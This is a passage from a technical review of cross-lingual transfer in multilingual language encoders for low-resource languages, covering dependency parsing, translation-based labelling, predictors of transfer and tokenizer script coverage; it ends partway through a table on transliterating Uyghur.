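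The older kind of system in this comparison is Stanza, a neural parser that starts from pretrained static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. The best encoder was a version of AfroXLMR, which is XLM-R with further pretraining on African languages. The table gives averages over the nine languages and separate results for isiXhosa.

| System | Tagging accuracy | UAS | LAS | LAS in isiXhosa |
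|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanza | 88.4 | 84.4 | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| mBERT | 88.4 | 78.9 | 68.8 | 56.2 |
| XLM-R large | 89.5 | 81.3 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| AfroXLMR large (76L) | 90.6 | 83.1 | 73.9 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted with five examples | 86.7 | 73.0 | 59.2 | 41.9 |

Stanza had the best LAS in seven of the nine languages, and the encoders led by half a point or less in the other two, Hausa and Yoruba. XLM-R's pretraining data included Swahili, but it still trailed Stanza by 7.9 points in that language.

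Much of the encoders' average lead on tagging comes from Naija, where Stanza scored 81.4 and every encoder scored at least 90. Without Naija, Stanza and XLM-R large both average 89.3, and only AfroXLMR stays ahead, by about one point. Naija is an English-based creole, so encoders trained on a lot of English probably have an advantage there.

Guan, Buzaaba and Fellbaum (2026), in *Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum*, asked how many labelled sentences an encoder needs before it overtakes an older parser. They used seven of the same African treebanks and added Afrikaans, Turkish, Romanian, Dutch and French. Their older parser was an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sentence word by word. They measured the encoder's extra errors as a share of the errors the LSTM made:

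relative error = (LAS of LSTM − LAS of encoder) / (100 − LAS of LSTM)

In isiXhosa, with 369 training sentences, the LSTM scored 70.4 and AfroXLMR 66.0, which means AfroXLMR made 15% more errors. In French, with 10,000 sentences, AfroXLMR made 35% fewer errors than the LSTM. A line fitted to the results from all twelve languages suggests that AfroXLMR needs about 850 training sentences to match the LSTM, and that RemBERT, another multilingual encoder, needs about 1,340. Most African treebanks are around that size or smaller.

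The crossover is only a rough estimate because the languages differ in much besides treebank size. Afrikaans, where the encoders won with 1,547 sentences, also has Dutch as a close relative. Guan and colleagues suggest cutting one large treebank down to various sizes, which would give a cleaner answer. They also found that encoders did relatively worse in languages with many distinct word forms, but isiXhosa strongly influences that result. It has the most word forms and the smallest treebank, and its test set has only 46 sentences.

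The size of the older parser's lead also depends on which older parser is tested. On the seven African languages in both studies, AfroXLMR large averaged 75.6 LAS in each study. Stanza averaged 79.8, a lead of about four points, while the LSTM averaged 76.2, a lead of less than one. The LSTM also received the correct part-of-speech tag of every word as input, and the encoders apparently did not. Across the parsing evidence, encoders have no clear advantage with under a thousand sentences and sometimes do much worse.

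These results also make the test a less clear measure of the encoder's knowledge. Guan and colleagues think the encoders lose partly because a few hundred sentences may be too few to adapt a large network's hundreds of millions of weights well. A poor score could then reflect unstable fine-tuning as well as weak pretraining, and comparing final scores does not separate the two.

Buzaaba and others tested Gemini 3.1 Pro by prompting it with each sentence already split into words and asking for every word's tag, head and relation. Its LAS was 42.4 with no examples and 59.2 with five. GPT-5.2 rose from 16.5 to 52.5. Both were strong models in early 2026, but both scored well below every fine-tuned encoder in the table. Many of the lost points came from mislabelled relations. With no examples, Gemini found the right head for 65% of the possessive constructions in a special category of the annotation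 scheme, but it never gave them the right label. It had probably never learnt that category, so part of its low score reflects unfamiliarity with the scheme rather than with the languages.

### What a few labelled sentences buy

Most low-resource languages do not have a treebank of even 500 sentences. Lauscher and colleagues measured how much far fewer sentences would help, using few-shot transfer from English with randomly chosen sentences. The table shows mBERT's averages across the target languages. The last column is a control in which the researchers skipped fine-tuning on English.

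| Task | No target labels | 10 sentences | 100 sentences | 1,000 sentences | 1,000 sentences, no English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing (UAS) | 53.0 | 66.7 | 74.8 | 82.7 | not published |
| Tagging | 67.2 | 80.2 | 87.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Named entity recognition | 79.3 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| Entailment (sentence pairs) | 65.9 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 40.2 |

Ten labelled sentences greatly improved parsing in some languages. In Japanese, the unlabelled attachment score (UAS) rose from 31.0 to 71.1 for mBERT and from 11.5 to 70.1 for XLM-R. In Swedish, which mBERT already parsed well after training on English, ten sentences made no difference. Longer sentences were more useful than short ones for parsing and tagging, since each contains more examples of grammar.

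For entailment, adding a thousand labelled pairs to the English training raised the score by about two points. Without the English training, mBERT scored only 40.2, not far above the 33.3 expected from guessing. For tagging, the English training did not help once there were 100 target-language sentences. Labels in the target language can thus replace English labels for grammar, where each word is an example, but not for entailment, where each pair of sentences is one example.

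The big gains do not come from low-resource languages. All 12 languages in the parsing test have plenty of text, and an encoder trained on a lot of Japanese may need only a few labelled examples to handle it well. Swahili, the study's only low-resource language, was tested only on entailment, where XLM-R's score rose from 64.0 to 64.1 with ten labelled pairs and to 66.8 with a thousand.

Buzaaba and colleagues fine-tuned AfroXLMR on an English treebank and then on five sentences in each African language. The five sentences raised the average labelled attachment score from 28.7 to 46.5. This is a large gain from so little data, but the same encoder reached 73.9 with the full training sets.

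They also tried other source languages. Naija, with extra sentences from an older treebank, had the best zero-shot average at 41.8, compared with 33.5 for Romanian and 28.7 for English. But that average includes Naija tested on itself and a Wolof score that may be an error, since adding the older Naija sentences to the training data raised LAS in Wolof from 16.8 to 62.8. Across the other seven languages, Naija, an African language, did no better than Romanian or Arabic, with all three averaging 34.2. French averaged 33.9 and English only 29.1.

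A parser trained on a handful of sentences partly learns the annotators' habits. The Swahili team used a catch-all relation for unclear cases 187 times per 1,000 words, while the Yoruba team never used it. A parser trained on another language hasn't learned these habits, so however well it handles Swahili, it will lose points on labels even when it finds the right heads.

Labelling data costs little compared with training a model, but it costs more in low-resource languages than general estimates imply. Lauscher and colleagues used published crowdsourcing rates to estimate that 1,000 parsed sentences would cost $280, or 28 cents each. The two African annotators for each language received $750 each, which comes to at least $1 per sentence in Swahili and $3 in isiXhosa.

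### Labels made by translation

Developers can also use translation to work around a lack of labelled data. *Cross-lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (García Ferrero, 2024) describes two main approaches. In translate-train, developers machine-translate the labelled English data into the target language and fine-tune the encoder on the result. In translate-test, they train the model on English data and translate each incoming text into English before the model processes it.

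For entailment or topic classification, the label stays the same after translation. Named entity recognition is harder because the labels belong to particular words. "Maria works in Nairobi" becomes "Maria anafanya kazi Nairobi" in Swahili, and a program must find which Swahili words correspond to the person and the place. This step, called label projection, goes wrong when the program splits one English name into pieces or matches two names to the same words.

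*To Translate or Not to Translate* (Ebing and Glavaš, 2023) compared these approaches with zero-shot transfer in 40 low-resource languages, using the large version of XLM-R and the open translation model NLLB. For the 28 languages that NLLB supports, the table shows scores on entailment in Indigenous languages of the Americas, sentiment in languages of Indonesia, and finding names in African languages. The last column averages the same three tasks over the 12 languages that NLLB does not support.

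| Method | Entailment | Sentiment | Names | Average, supported | Average, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer from English | 44.7 | 71.2 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| Translate-train, plus the original English | 62.4 | 79.7 | 64.1 | 68.8 | 59.0 |
| Translate-test | 52.9 | 80.9 | 54.1 | 62.6 | 46.3 |

Where the translation system supports the language, both approaches beat zero-shot transfer on every task. Combining them gave the best results for entailment and sentiment. Ebing and Glavaš translated the English training data into the target language, and from there into English, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They trained a model on each version and averaged the models' answers on test texts translated the same way. This combination scored 66.1 on entailment and 83.9 on sentiment, but only 45.8 on names, worse than zero-shot transfer.

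For languages that NLLB does not support, the study used the most similar supported language instead. Translate-train gained 4.9 points over zero-shot transfer, but translate-test lost 7.8 because NLLB had to process text in an unsupported language as if it were the related one. Translation quality also matters more for translate-test in general. On languages that both systems support, replacing NLLB with Google Translate raised translate-test from 64.3 to 70.1 and left translate-train almost unchanged.

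These gains are probably somewhat inflated. The entailment and sentiment tests are translations, and translated text is easier for a machine to translate. Some of the improvement in entailment probably also comes from clues that survive translation, as Ebrahimi and others showed in their tests.

Labels made by translation also help less than human ones. On African names, they raised XLM-R's score from 47.9 to 64.1. In tests by Adelani and others, the same model scored 85.1 after training on labels made by native speakers of each language. The comparison is rough, because the 85.1 covers two more languages and also counts dates, but it suggests that translated labels give a little less than half of the improvement that human labels do.

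## What predicts transfer, and what controlled experiments show about its causes

Zero-shot scores range from nearly as good as English to no better than guessing, and developers would like to predict where a given language will fall. A language's score is likely to depend on how closely it resembles the source language, usually English, and how much of its text was in the encoder's pretraining data. Researchers have tested both properties by comparing scores across real languages. A few have also altered a language artificially so that only one property changes, then trained new models on the result.

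### Correlations with similarity and pretraining text

Lauscher and colleagues took their measures of similarity from lang2vec, a public collection of vectors that describe the world's languages. The syntax vector records features such as whether the subject comes before or after the verb. The phonology vector records features of the sound system, such as the ratio of consonants to vowels. Other vectors cover the inventory of sounds, the language family and the location on the globe. The similarity of two languages is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

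sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If the syntax vector had only four yes-or-no entries, with (1, 0, 1, 1) for English and (1, 0, 0, 1) for another language, the cosine similarity of the two vectors would be 2 / (√3 × √2), or about 0.82. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1.

For each task, the researchers correlated the zero-shot scores of mBERT and XLM-R with these similarities to English and with the amount of pretraining text in each language. A correlation of 1 means that scores rise in a straight line with the property, and 0 means no linear relation.

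| Task | Syntax, mBERT | Syntax, XLM-R | Sound system, mBERT | Sound system, XLM-R | Text size, mBERT | Text size, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Tagging | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Named entity recognition | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Entailment | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Question answering | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

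The correlation with text size averages 0.54 on the first three tasks and 0.79 on entailment and question answering. Lauscher and colleagues think that a model needs a great deal of text to learn what words mean, but less to learn how a language arranges them. Similarity to English would matter for parsing and tagging because a tagger fine-tuned on English does badly on sequences that English lacks, as Hu and others found.

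These correlations support only the claim that text size matters more for meaning than for grammar. The results are often summed up as similarity predicting grammar and size predicting meaning, but that is too simple, because syntactic similarity correlated more strongly with entailment scores than text size did for both models. Similarity between sound systems also correlated highly with scores, which is odd because neither model processes sound. It probably stands in for something else that related or neighbouring languages share.

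Lauscher and colleagues then tried to predict a new language's score by combining the properties in a linear regression. They had only 11 to 14 languages per task, too few to set some aside for testing, so they predicted each language's score from a regression fitted to all the others. They added properties one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the correlation between predicted and real scores, and stopped when no remaining property improved it.

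The regression did best on entailment. For XLM-R, it weighted syntactic similarity and text size almost equally, and its predictions were off by an average of 2.0 points, while the actual drops from English ranged from 5.8 to 20.2 points. On tagging with XLM-R, the average error was 11.0 points. On question answering, the regression selected only text size for mBERT and only sound system for XLM-R. Both models were tested on the same languages and questions, so the selections probably reflected chance patterns.

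The researchers also chose the properties using the same leave-one-out correlations they report, so the predictions look somewhat better than they would on languages outside the study. With only 14 languages, the correlation of 0.70 between text size and XLM-R's entailment scores is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9. Later studies have not always used much bigger samples. *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (2025), on choosing source languages for tagging, covers 20 target languages, 13 of them Indo-European.

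### Well-resourced languages tend to resemble English

Even a precise correlation would not show what causes better transfer. Lauscher and colleagues note that languages closer to English also tend to have more pretraining text. German and French are close to English and have plenty of text, while Swahili is distant and has little. If a model scores high on German and low on Swahili, either difference could be responsible. Wu and Dredze's regression had the same difficulty separating the effects of text and labels.

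A partial correlation shows how much depends on this overlap. It measures how closely size and score go together among languages that are equally similar to English:

partial = (a − b × c) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Here a is the correlation of size with score, b is the correlation of similarity with score, and c is the correlation of size with similarity. For XLM-R on entailment, a is 0.70 and b is 0.88 for syntactic similarity. If c were 0.5, the partial correlation would be 0.63, and size would matter a good deal independently of similarity. If c were 0.8, the partial correlation would be about zero, and similarity would account for the whole correlation between size and score. Fourteen languages are too few to estimate these correlations precisely enough to decide between the two cases.

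Languages with a lot of text but little similarity to English, or the reverse, are more informative. Hindi and Urdu are Indo-European, like English, and Chinese is not, but Chinese has much more text. XLM-R lost 11.0 points on Chinese entailment, 14.2 on Hindi and 17.3 on Urdu, so the amount of text seems to have some effect of its own. The study included no language that is close to English but has little text, such as Faroese.

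Looking only at low-resource languages does not solve the problem either. Nie, Liang and colleagues (*Cross-Lingual Retrieval Augmented Prompt for Low-Resource Languages*, 2022) tested mBERT without fine-tuning on ten languages, including Burmese, Javanese and Telugu. They put a similar English sentence and its label before each test sentence and had mBERT fill in a blank. Scores rose with similarity to the language that supplied the examples and with the amount of pretraining text. But they made their test sets with Google Translate, and translation software is usually worse for languages with less text, so some of the correlation with text could come from worse test sentences. They checked the translations against human ones only for Swahili and Urdu.

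### Over a hundred target languages

The largest of these comparisons is on part-of-speech tagging, the only task with good data in so many languages. De Vries, Wieling and Nissim (2022), in *Make the Best of Cross-lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned the base XLM-R separately on 65 source languages and tested each version on 105 target languages. Accuracy averaged 94.1% when the source and target were the same language and 57.4% when they were different.

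A mixed-effects regression on the scores estimated the effect of each measured property, while allowing each source language, target language and target family to be easier or harder for unmeasured reasons. The effects, in points of accuracy, were as follows.

| Property | Effect |
|---|---|
| Target language was in XLM-R's pretraining text | +19.2 |
| Source language was in the pretraining text | +5.6 |
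| Both were (added to the two effects above) | +7.4 |
| Source and target belong to the same family | +6.8 |
| Same type of writing system, such as two alphabets | +3.6 |
| Same writing system | +1.4 |
| Same order of subject, object and verb | +1.3 |
| Basic vocabulary as different as possible, compared with as similar as possible | −12.7 |

The vocabulary measure compares the pronunciation of about 40 basic words in the two languages. For two of the effects, +7.4 and +6.8, the published standard error equals the effect. This is probably a misprint, because the researchers report every effect as significant at the 1% level.

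When the source language is in XLM-R's pretraining data, a target language that is also in the data scores 26.6 points higher than one that is not (19.2 + 7.4). No other single property has an effect this large, but the similarity effects add up. A source that matches the target in family, script and word order, and has the most similar vocabulary, adds 25.8 points compared with one that has none of these similarities. In practice, few low-resource languages have a source that close with labelled data.

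Lauscher and colleagues found that the amount of pretraining text mattered relatively little for tagging, but all of their languages had some. De Vries and colleagues compared languages that were in the pretraining text with languages that were not, and found that inclusion was important. Both results would follow if a tagger needs some pretraining text in a language but gains little from a great deal more.

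Text in a close relative can partly substitute for text in the language itself. Of the 65 source languages, 12 were missing from XLM-R's pretraining. Nine of these, including Maltese, Wolof and Naija, ranked in the bottom quarter of sources. The three that did not were Faroese, Old East Slavic and Western Armenian, each mutually intelligible in writing with a language that XLM-R had seen. When de Vries and colleagues counted these three as seen, the measured properties explained 54.6% of the variation in scores, up from 47.1%.

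The rest of the variation is associated with particular languages, mostly target languages, or remains unexplained. The seen and unseen groups also differ in other ways. The unseen targets include Akkadian, an extinct language of Mesopotamia, and Warlpiri, an Australian language in the class with virtually no digital text. Their test sentences may be unusual as well as unfamiliar to the model. The regression adjusts for language family and script, but it can't adjust for everything that makes Akkadian hard to tag.

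### More languages or more examples

*Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2025) used word senses in 28 languages to test whether fine-tuning on many languages helps a model transfer to a new one, as developers often assume. In the main task, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "date" could mean a romantic evening in one and a calendar day in the other. Guessing scores 50%. Transfer is hard because languages group meanings differently. English "mole" can be an animal or a mark on the skin, while the Hindi word for the mark, "til", also means sesame seed.

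On some tests, XLM-R fine-tuned on all the available languages beat versions fine-tuned on one language, but it had 122,400 training examples and the English version had 15,100. When Goworek and Dubossarsky gave each version 8,750 examples, accuracy on the two main benchmarks fell by about 5 points for the multilingual version and 0.6 for the English one. They then removed the test language from the multilingual training data, so that both versions were zero-shot. English-only training did better on all six tests in German, French, Hindi and Chinese, by 0.1 to 5.1 points. Most of the apparent benefit of training on many languages came from having more examples, some of them in the test language.

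The remaining differences between target languages were associated with the amount of pretraining text in each language. Accuracy correlated strongly with the logarithm of that amount on most benchmarks, but on one there was no correlation, for unclear reasons. Syntactic similarity predicted accuracy less strongly and less consistently, and it was again highly correlated with the amount of text.

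Goworek and Dubossarsky partly avoided this overlap by using MuRIL, an encoder pretrained only on English and 16 Indian languages. When they fine-tuned it on French or German, it transferred better to Hindi than to English, even though French and German are much closer to English. MuRIL's pretraining data contained less Hindi than English, but it also included many languages related to Hindi, some in the same script. This is some of the better evidence that pretraining coverage matters independently of similarity, although the Hindi test covers only 60 nouns and may be easier than the English one.

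### Copies of English with nothing in common

To isolate a cause, researchers can build an artificial language that differs from a real one in a single respect. They first tested shared word pieces. A subword vocabulary gives "Berlin" or "2019" the same vector in every language that uses the string, and these shared vectors might help align the languages' other representations. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) reports that an English-only BERT fine-tuned to find names in one language could find them in another only to the extent that the two languages shared word pieces, with F1 near zero across scripts. mBERT does transfer across scripts, so something besides shared pieces must be involved.

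K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, removed the word pieces that languages share. They shifted the code of every character in the English Wikipedia by a large constant to make "Fake-English", which keeps English grammar, meanings and word frequencies but shares no characters with any other text. The model receives each word piece as an arbitrary index number, so it cannot detect the shift. They then pretrained BERT models on either English or Fake-English, paired with Spanish, Hindi or Russian, and compared the models' zero-shot scores.

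To test the effect of word order, they also pretrained models on text in both languages after randomly swapping word pieces within each sentence. They left the fine-tuning text in its normal order.

| Target | Entailment from English | Entailment from Fake-English | Entailment, heavily shuffled | Names from English | Names from Fake-English | Names, heavily shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
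| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 | 62.5 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 39.4 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 | 43.1 | 61.6 | 62.9 | 2.9 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 | 53.6 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 16.3 |

Removing every shared word piece lowered entailment scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points. On name recognition, Spanish and Hindi scores rose slightly, and only the Russian score fell. Shuffling word order lowered entailment scores by 8 to 17 points and name recognition scores by far more. When the researchers replaced the target language's text with random words drawn at their natural frequencies, entailment accuracy fell to about 35%, close to guessing. K and colleagues concluded that structural similarity matters and shared word pieces hardly matter. They define structure as everything about a language except its written symbols, and admit that this definition is loose.

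The shuffling test isolates similarity less cleanly than the Fake-English test isolates word pieces. A model whose Hindi training text is all scrambled learns less Hindi, which would lower its Hindi scores even if the two languages had identical word order. Lauscher and colleagues add that Spanish, Hindi and Russian are all Indo-European languages with large Wikipedias, so the result is weak evidence about a language like Wolof.

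The same experiments showed that deeper models transfer better. With the total number of weights held roughly constant, a one-layer model's entailment score fell 21.6 points from Fake-English to Russian, while a 24-layer model's fell 11.3. The deeper model also scored higher in both languages.

### When script and word order both differ

Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, extended the idea to four source languages: English, French, Hindi and Arabic. They made four altered copies of each language's text and pretrained a bilingual model on each pairing of an original with one of its copies, using about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. One copy had a new script, another had reversed word order, and a third had randomly shuffled word order. For the fourth, a program rearranged each sentence into the word order of another real language,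 using English order for French, Hindi and Arabic, and French order for English.

They fine-tuned each model on the original language, tested it on the copy, and subtracted the score the same model got when fine-tuned on labeled data in the copy. A result of zero means transfer worked as well as direct training. The table gives averages over the four languages.

| Change in the copy | Entailment | Names | Tagging | Question answering |
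|---|---|---|---|---|
| New script | −1.0 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Order of another real language | −0.9 | −14.6 | −4.4 | – |
| Shuffled order | −3.6 | −26.3 | −11.2 | – |
| Reversed order | −10.2 | −49.1 | −30.2 | −32.8 |

Changing the script alone did almost no harm, which agrees with K and colleagues. Deshpande and colleagues found much larger losses in English when they changed script and word order together. On entailment, scores fell 2 points with a new script, 3 with reversed word order, and 19 with both. On tagging, adding a new script lowered the score by a further 42 points for the reversed copy and by over 40 for the shuffled copy. Deshpande and colleagues concluded that shared word pieces do matter when languages differ in word order.

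The 40-point figure comes from reversed or scrambled English, which no real language resembles. When the copy had French word order, adding a new script lowered scores by a further 3 points on entailment, 6 on names and 1 on tagging. French is a mild test because its basic word order matches that of English. For a pair like English and Japanese, which put the verb in different places and share no script, the loss probably lies between these extremes, but the experiment does not show where.

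The two studies' conclusions can be reconciled by looking at the language pairs they tested. K and colleagues' Fake-English could only remove word pieces that the languages in a pair shared. English and Hindi have different word orders, but they also have different scripts, so Fake-English removed little more than numerals, punctuation and a few Latin-script names. English and Spanish share many word pieces, but their word orders are similar enough for the model to transfer without them. None of the three pairs combined many shared word pieces with very different word orders. Deshpande and colleagues' pairing of English with reversed English did, because both contained exactly the same words until the researchers changed the script.

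Shared pieces and similar word order therefore seem to be substitutes. The model has one vector for a piece that appears in both languages, which helps it match them. Without shared pieces, it has to match the languages by how their words are used, which works only if the patterns of use are alike. Many low-resource languages have both an unfamiliar script and an unfamiliar word order, so the model has neither kind of help. It also has little text from which to learn their patterns.

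Transfer also depends on where the text comes from. In tests on pairs of English-like languages that differed only in script, transfer was better when the text for both came from Wikipedia than when the text for one came from Wikipedia and the text for the other from general web pages. The gap was 2 points on question answering and 17 on names. A language whose online text covers different subjects from the English text would therefore be at a disadvantage even if it had just as much text.

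### Whether the word vectors line up

Deshpande and colleagues looked for a single measure that would account for all these results, and found one in the vectors that the model stores for its word pieces. A copy with a new script has exactly one counterpart for each piece of the original. For each original piece, the researchers searched the copy's vocabulary for the nearest vector and checked whether it belonged to the counterpart:

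alignment = (pieces whose nearest vector is their counterpart) / (all pieces)

A word piece such as "dog" counts as aligned if the nearest vector to it belongs to "dog" in the new script. Across the altered pairs, the ranking by alignment nearly matched the ranking by transfer, with rank correlations of 0.94 for entailment, 0.93 for name recognition and 0.89 for tagging. Alignment was poor for the copies with both scrambled order and a new script, and for those made from a different kind of text.

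This plausibly explains how the other factors act. Shared word pieces, similar word order and similar subject matter all help the model place equivalent words near each other, so fine-tuning on one language carries over to the other. It also fits a result from K and colleagues, who found that entailment accuracy fell from 59.6% when both sentences were in Hindi to 45.7% when the first was in Fake-English and the second in Hindi. They suggest that the model relies partly on matching words between the two sentences, which would work badly across languages if the vectors match only roughly.

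The correlation rests on only a few altered pairs, and a third factor could drive both alignment and transfer. The direct test is to improve alignment and see whether transfer improves. Deshpande and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to align mBERT-style models after pretraining, which gained only about 2 points on entailment. They expect larger gains from building alignment into pretraining, when the model could still adapt to it, but their paper does not test this.

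The literature review in *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) describes closeness between languages as an inconsistent predictor of transfer, with an effect that varies by task. It cites studies in which similarity between the model's internal representations of the languages tracked transfer more closely. That similarity is of limited use to developers, because measuring it requires the model and some matched text in both languages.

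### Swapping an English state into a Swahili caption

Han, Moon and colleagues went further in August 2026 by changing a model's internal state while it was running. In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, they studied encoders that turn pictures and captions into vectors in the same space, so that software can match them. They used 1,000 pictures with captions in 11 languages and counted how often the right caption ranked first for a picture. MetaCLIP-2, one of their two main encoders, scored 69.4% with English captions and 22.1% with Swahili ones.

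The first experiment tested a popular explanation, that the final vectors carry a strong mark of the caption's language which crowds out its meaning. A simple classifier could name the language from the vector 99.8% of the time, so the mark exists. But mathematically erasing it lowered the average score of the five low-resource languages from 44.1% to 43.0%, which suggests that the mark was not causing the errors.

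The next test concerned the marker that the encoder places at the end of each caption. The vector at this marker collects information from the words as it passes through the layers, and the encoder turns its last version into the caption's final vector. The experiment had three steps:

1. Run the Swahili caption through the first 21 of MetaCLIP-2's 24 text layers.
2. Replace the vector at the end marker with the one that the English caption of the same picture produced at that point, and leave the vectors of the Swahili words alone.
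3. Run the last three layers as usual and compare the result with the pictures.

Putting in the vector of an English caption of the same picture raised MetaCLIP-2's Swahili score from 22.1% to 69.1%, almost the English level. Its average across the five low-resource languages rose from 44.1% to 73.4%, and the average for the other encoder, SigLIP-2, rose from 21.7% to 66.6%. The vector of an unrelated English caption cut MetaCLIP-2's average to 7.7%, so the gain did not come merely from the vector being English. A French caption of the same picture raised the Swahili score more than the English one did, to 78.7%.

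This shows that the last three layers and the picture side of the encoder can work for Swahili if they receive a good vector. The problem is in the earlier layers, which build a poor vector from the Swahili words. The gain from the swap is less impressive than it looks, because after 21 layers the English vector already contains most of the English caption's meaning, so the encoder is largely matching the picture to English text. When Han and colleagues made the same swap after only the first three or four layers, the average changed by only +1.4 points in MetaCLIP-2 and −0.1 in SigLIP-2. The remaining layers continued to process the Swahili words and presumably overwrote the benefit.

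Their retraining experiment is more relevant to users, who have no English caption to swap in. They retrained only the first four layers of MetaCLIP-2 on a million English captions machine-translated into the other ten languages. The Swahili score rose to 42.1% and the low-resource average to 53.7%, with no average loss for the well-resourced languages. Retraining the early layers therefore closed part of the gap, though less than half of it for Swahili.

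Neither experiment explains why the early layers handle Swahili badly. Han and colleagues list the amount of training data, how words are split, the network's design and the course of training as possible causes. Languages with less pretraining data diverged further from English in the early layers, with rank correlations of −0.88 in one encoder and −0.64 in the other. But these correlations come from ten languages, and those with less data also tend to have worse data and poorer vocabulary coverage. The 2020 correlations have the same confound, and the researchers say that separating the causes would take controlled pretraining runs.

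They have not yet tested the result on text-only encoders such as XLM-R. They also use "low-resource" in a narrower sense, to mean rare in the web data used to pretrain vision-language models, so they include Hindi, which has much more text than most languages. They left out Māori partly because machine translation into it was not good enough, so the retraining method remains untested on languages that lack a decent translation system.

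## Experiments on scripts and vocabularies

Han and colleagues suspected that one cause is the way software splits text into pieces before it reaches an encoder's first layer. Other researchers have tested this by changing a language's script or the model's vocabulary and comparing scores before and after. The change helps greatly when the vocabulary lacks the language's characters. In other cases it may help a little, do nothing or lower the score.

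### How a word falls apart

mBERT's splitting program takes the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then the longest that matches what follows, and so on to the end. In a well-covered language, most words come out as one or two pieces. If the vocabulary has a script's letters but few combinations of them, the program falls back on single characters, which mean little by themselves. If the vocabulary lacks even one letter of a word, the program replaces the whole word with an unknown token. All unknown words share one vector, so mBERT receives the same input for the Amharic word for "church" as for the one for "Ethiopians".

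Fragmentation also reduces how much text a model can process. Developers often limit an encoder's input to 128 pieces to save computing time, and the software discards anything beyond that. The limit allows about 98 words in a language that averages 1.3 pieces per word and 32 in one that averages 4. A topic classifier would then process all of a 90-word news item in the first language and about a third of it in the second.

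*When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning* (Muller, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) cites a count in which more than 77% of mBERT's vocabulary is in the Latin script and only 1% is in the Georgian script. In a vocabulary of 110,000 pieces, that is about 85,000 Latin pieces and 1,100 Georgian ones. Some imbalance is reasonable because dozens of languages share the Latin pieces, but some scripts have even fewer pieces than Georgian, or almost none.

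Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *UNKs Everywhere*, built a separate vocabulary of 10,000 pieces for each of 17 languages and counted the pieces that mBERT's own vocabulary could not spell. The share was 86% for Amharic, 85% for Divehi, 79% for Khmer, 75% for Sinhala, 66% for Tibetan and 30% for Sindhi. It was 7% or less for the other languages. Sindhi uses the Arabic script, which mBERT covers, but adds letters that Arabic lacks, which probably explains its high figure.

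mBERT did worse at finding names zero-shot as this share grew (correlation −0.80). Most of that correlation comes from the contrast between the five uncovered scripts and everything else, so it is weak evidence about the effect of small differences in coverage. The figures are also specific to mBERT. XLM-R has a larger vocabulary, and Conneau and colleagues included Amharic, Khmer and Sinhala in its pretraining text.

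### Fifteen languages that mBERT had never seen

Muller and colleagues chose 15 languages missing from mBERT's pretraining text and tested tagging, parsing and named entity recognition wherever labelled data existed. They fine-tuned every system on labels in the language itself, so most of their scores are not zero-shot. For each language they compared four systems:

- mBERT, fine-tuned on the task
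- mBERT after language adaptation on whatever unlabelled text they could find
- a smaller BERT model trained from scratch on that text alone
- an older system, an LSTM with static word vectors

They called a language easy if mBERT beat the older system without adaptation, intermediate if mBERT needed adaptation to do so, and hard if mBERT did worse either way. The table shows one language from each group.

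| Language | Task | mBERT | Adapted mBERT | Single-language BERT | Older system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faroese (easy) | Tagging | 96.3 | 96.5 | 91.1 | 95.4 |
| | Parsing (LAS) | 84.0 | 86.4 | 67.6 | 83.1 |
| | Names (F1) | 52.1 | 58.3 | 39.3 | 44.8 |
| Maltese (intermediate) | Tagging | 92.0 | 96.4 | 92.1 | 96.0 |
| | Parsing (LAS) | 74.4 | 82.1 | 66.5 | 79.7 |
| | Names (F1) | 61.2 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 63.1 |
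| Uyghur (hard) | Tagging | 77.0 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 90.0 |
| | Parsing (LAS) | 45.5 | 48.9 | 57.3 | 67.9 |
| | Names (F1) | 24.3 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 53.8 |

Besides Faroese, the easy languages were Swiss German, Naija and Mingrelian. All four have a close relative in mBERT's pretraining text that uses the same script, such as Danish for Faroese and Georgian for Mingrelian. The hard languages were Uyghur, Sindhi and Sorani Kurdish, which all use forms of the Arabic script.

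The labels describe how mBERT compares with the older system, not how accurate it is. Swiss German counts as easy although mBERT's LAS was only 41.2, because the older system scored 32.2. The boundaries between groups are also not strict. In Bambara the older system parsed slightly better than the adapted mBERT (76.2 against 75.4), and Muller and colleagues put the language in the intermediate group mainly because of its tagging results.

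### Rewriting the hard languages in Latin letters

If the script was the obstacle, changing it should raise the scores. Muller and colleagues wrote rules that turn each Uyghur letter into the letter Turkish uses for the same sound. The Arabic letter for "sh", for example, becomes "ş". They wrote similar rules for Sorani, based on the spelling of Kurmanji, a related Kurdish language that uses Latin letters. They used a standard conversion program for languages in Cyrillic and Georgian script. The table gives scores before and after the change.

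| Language and task | mBERT | Adapted mBERT | Older system, original script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur parsing (LAS) | 45.7 → 65.0 | 48.9 → 66.8 | 67.9 |
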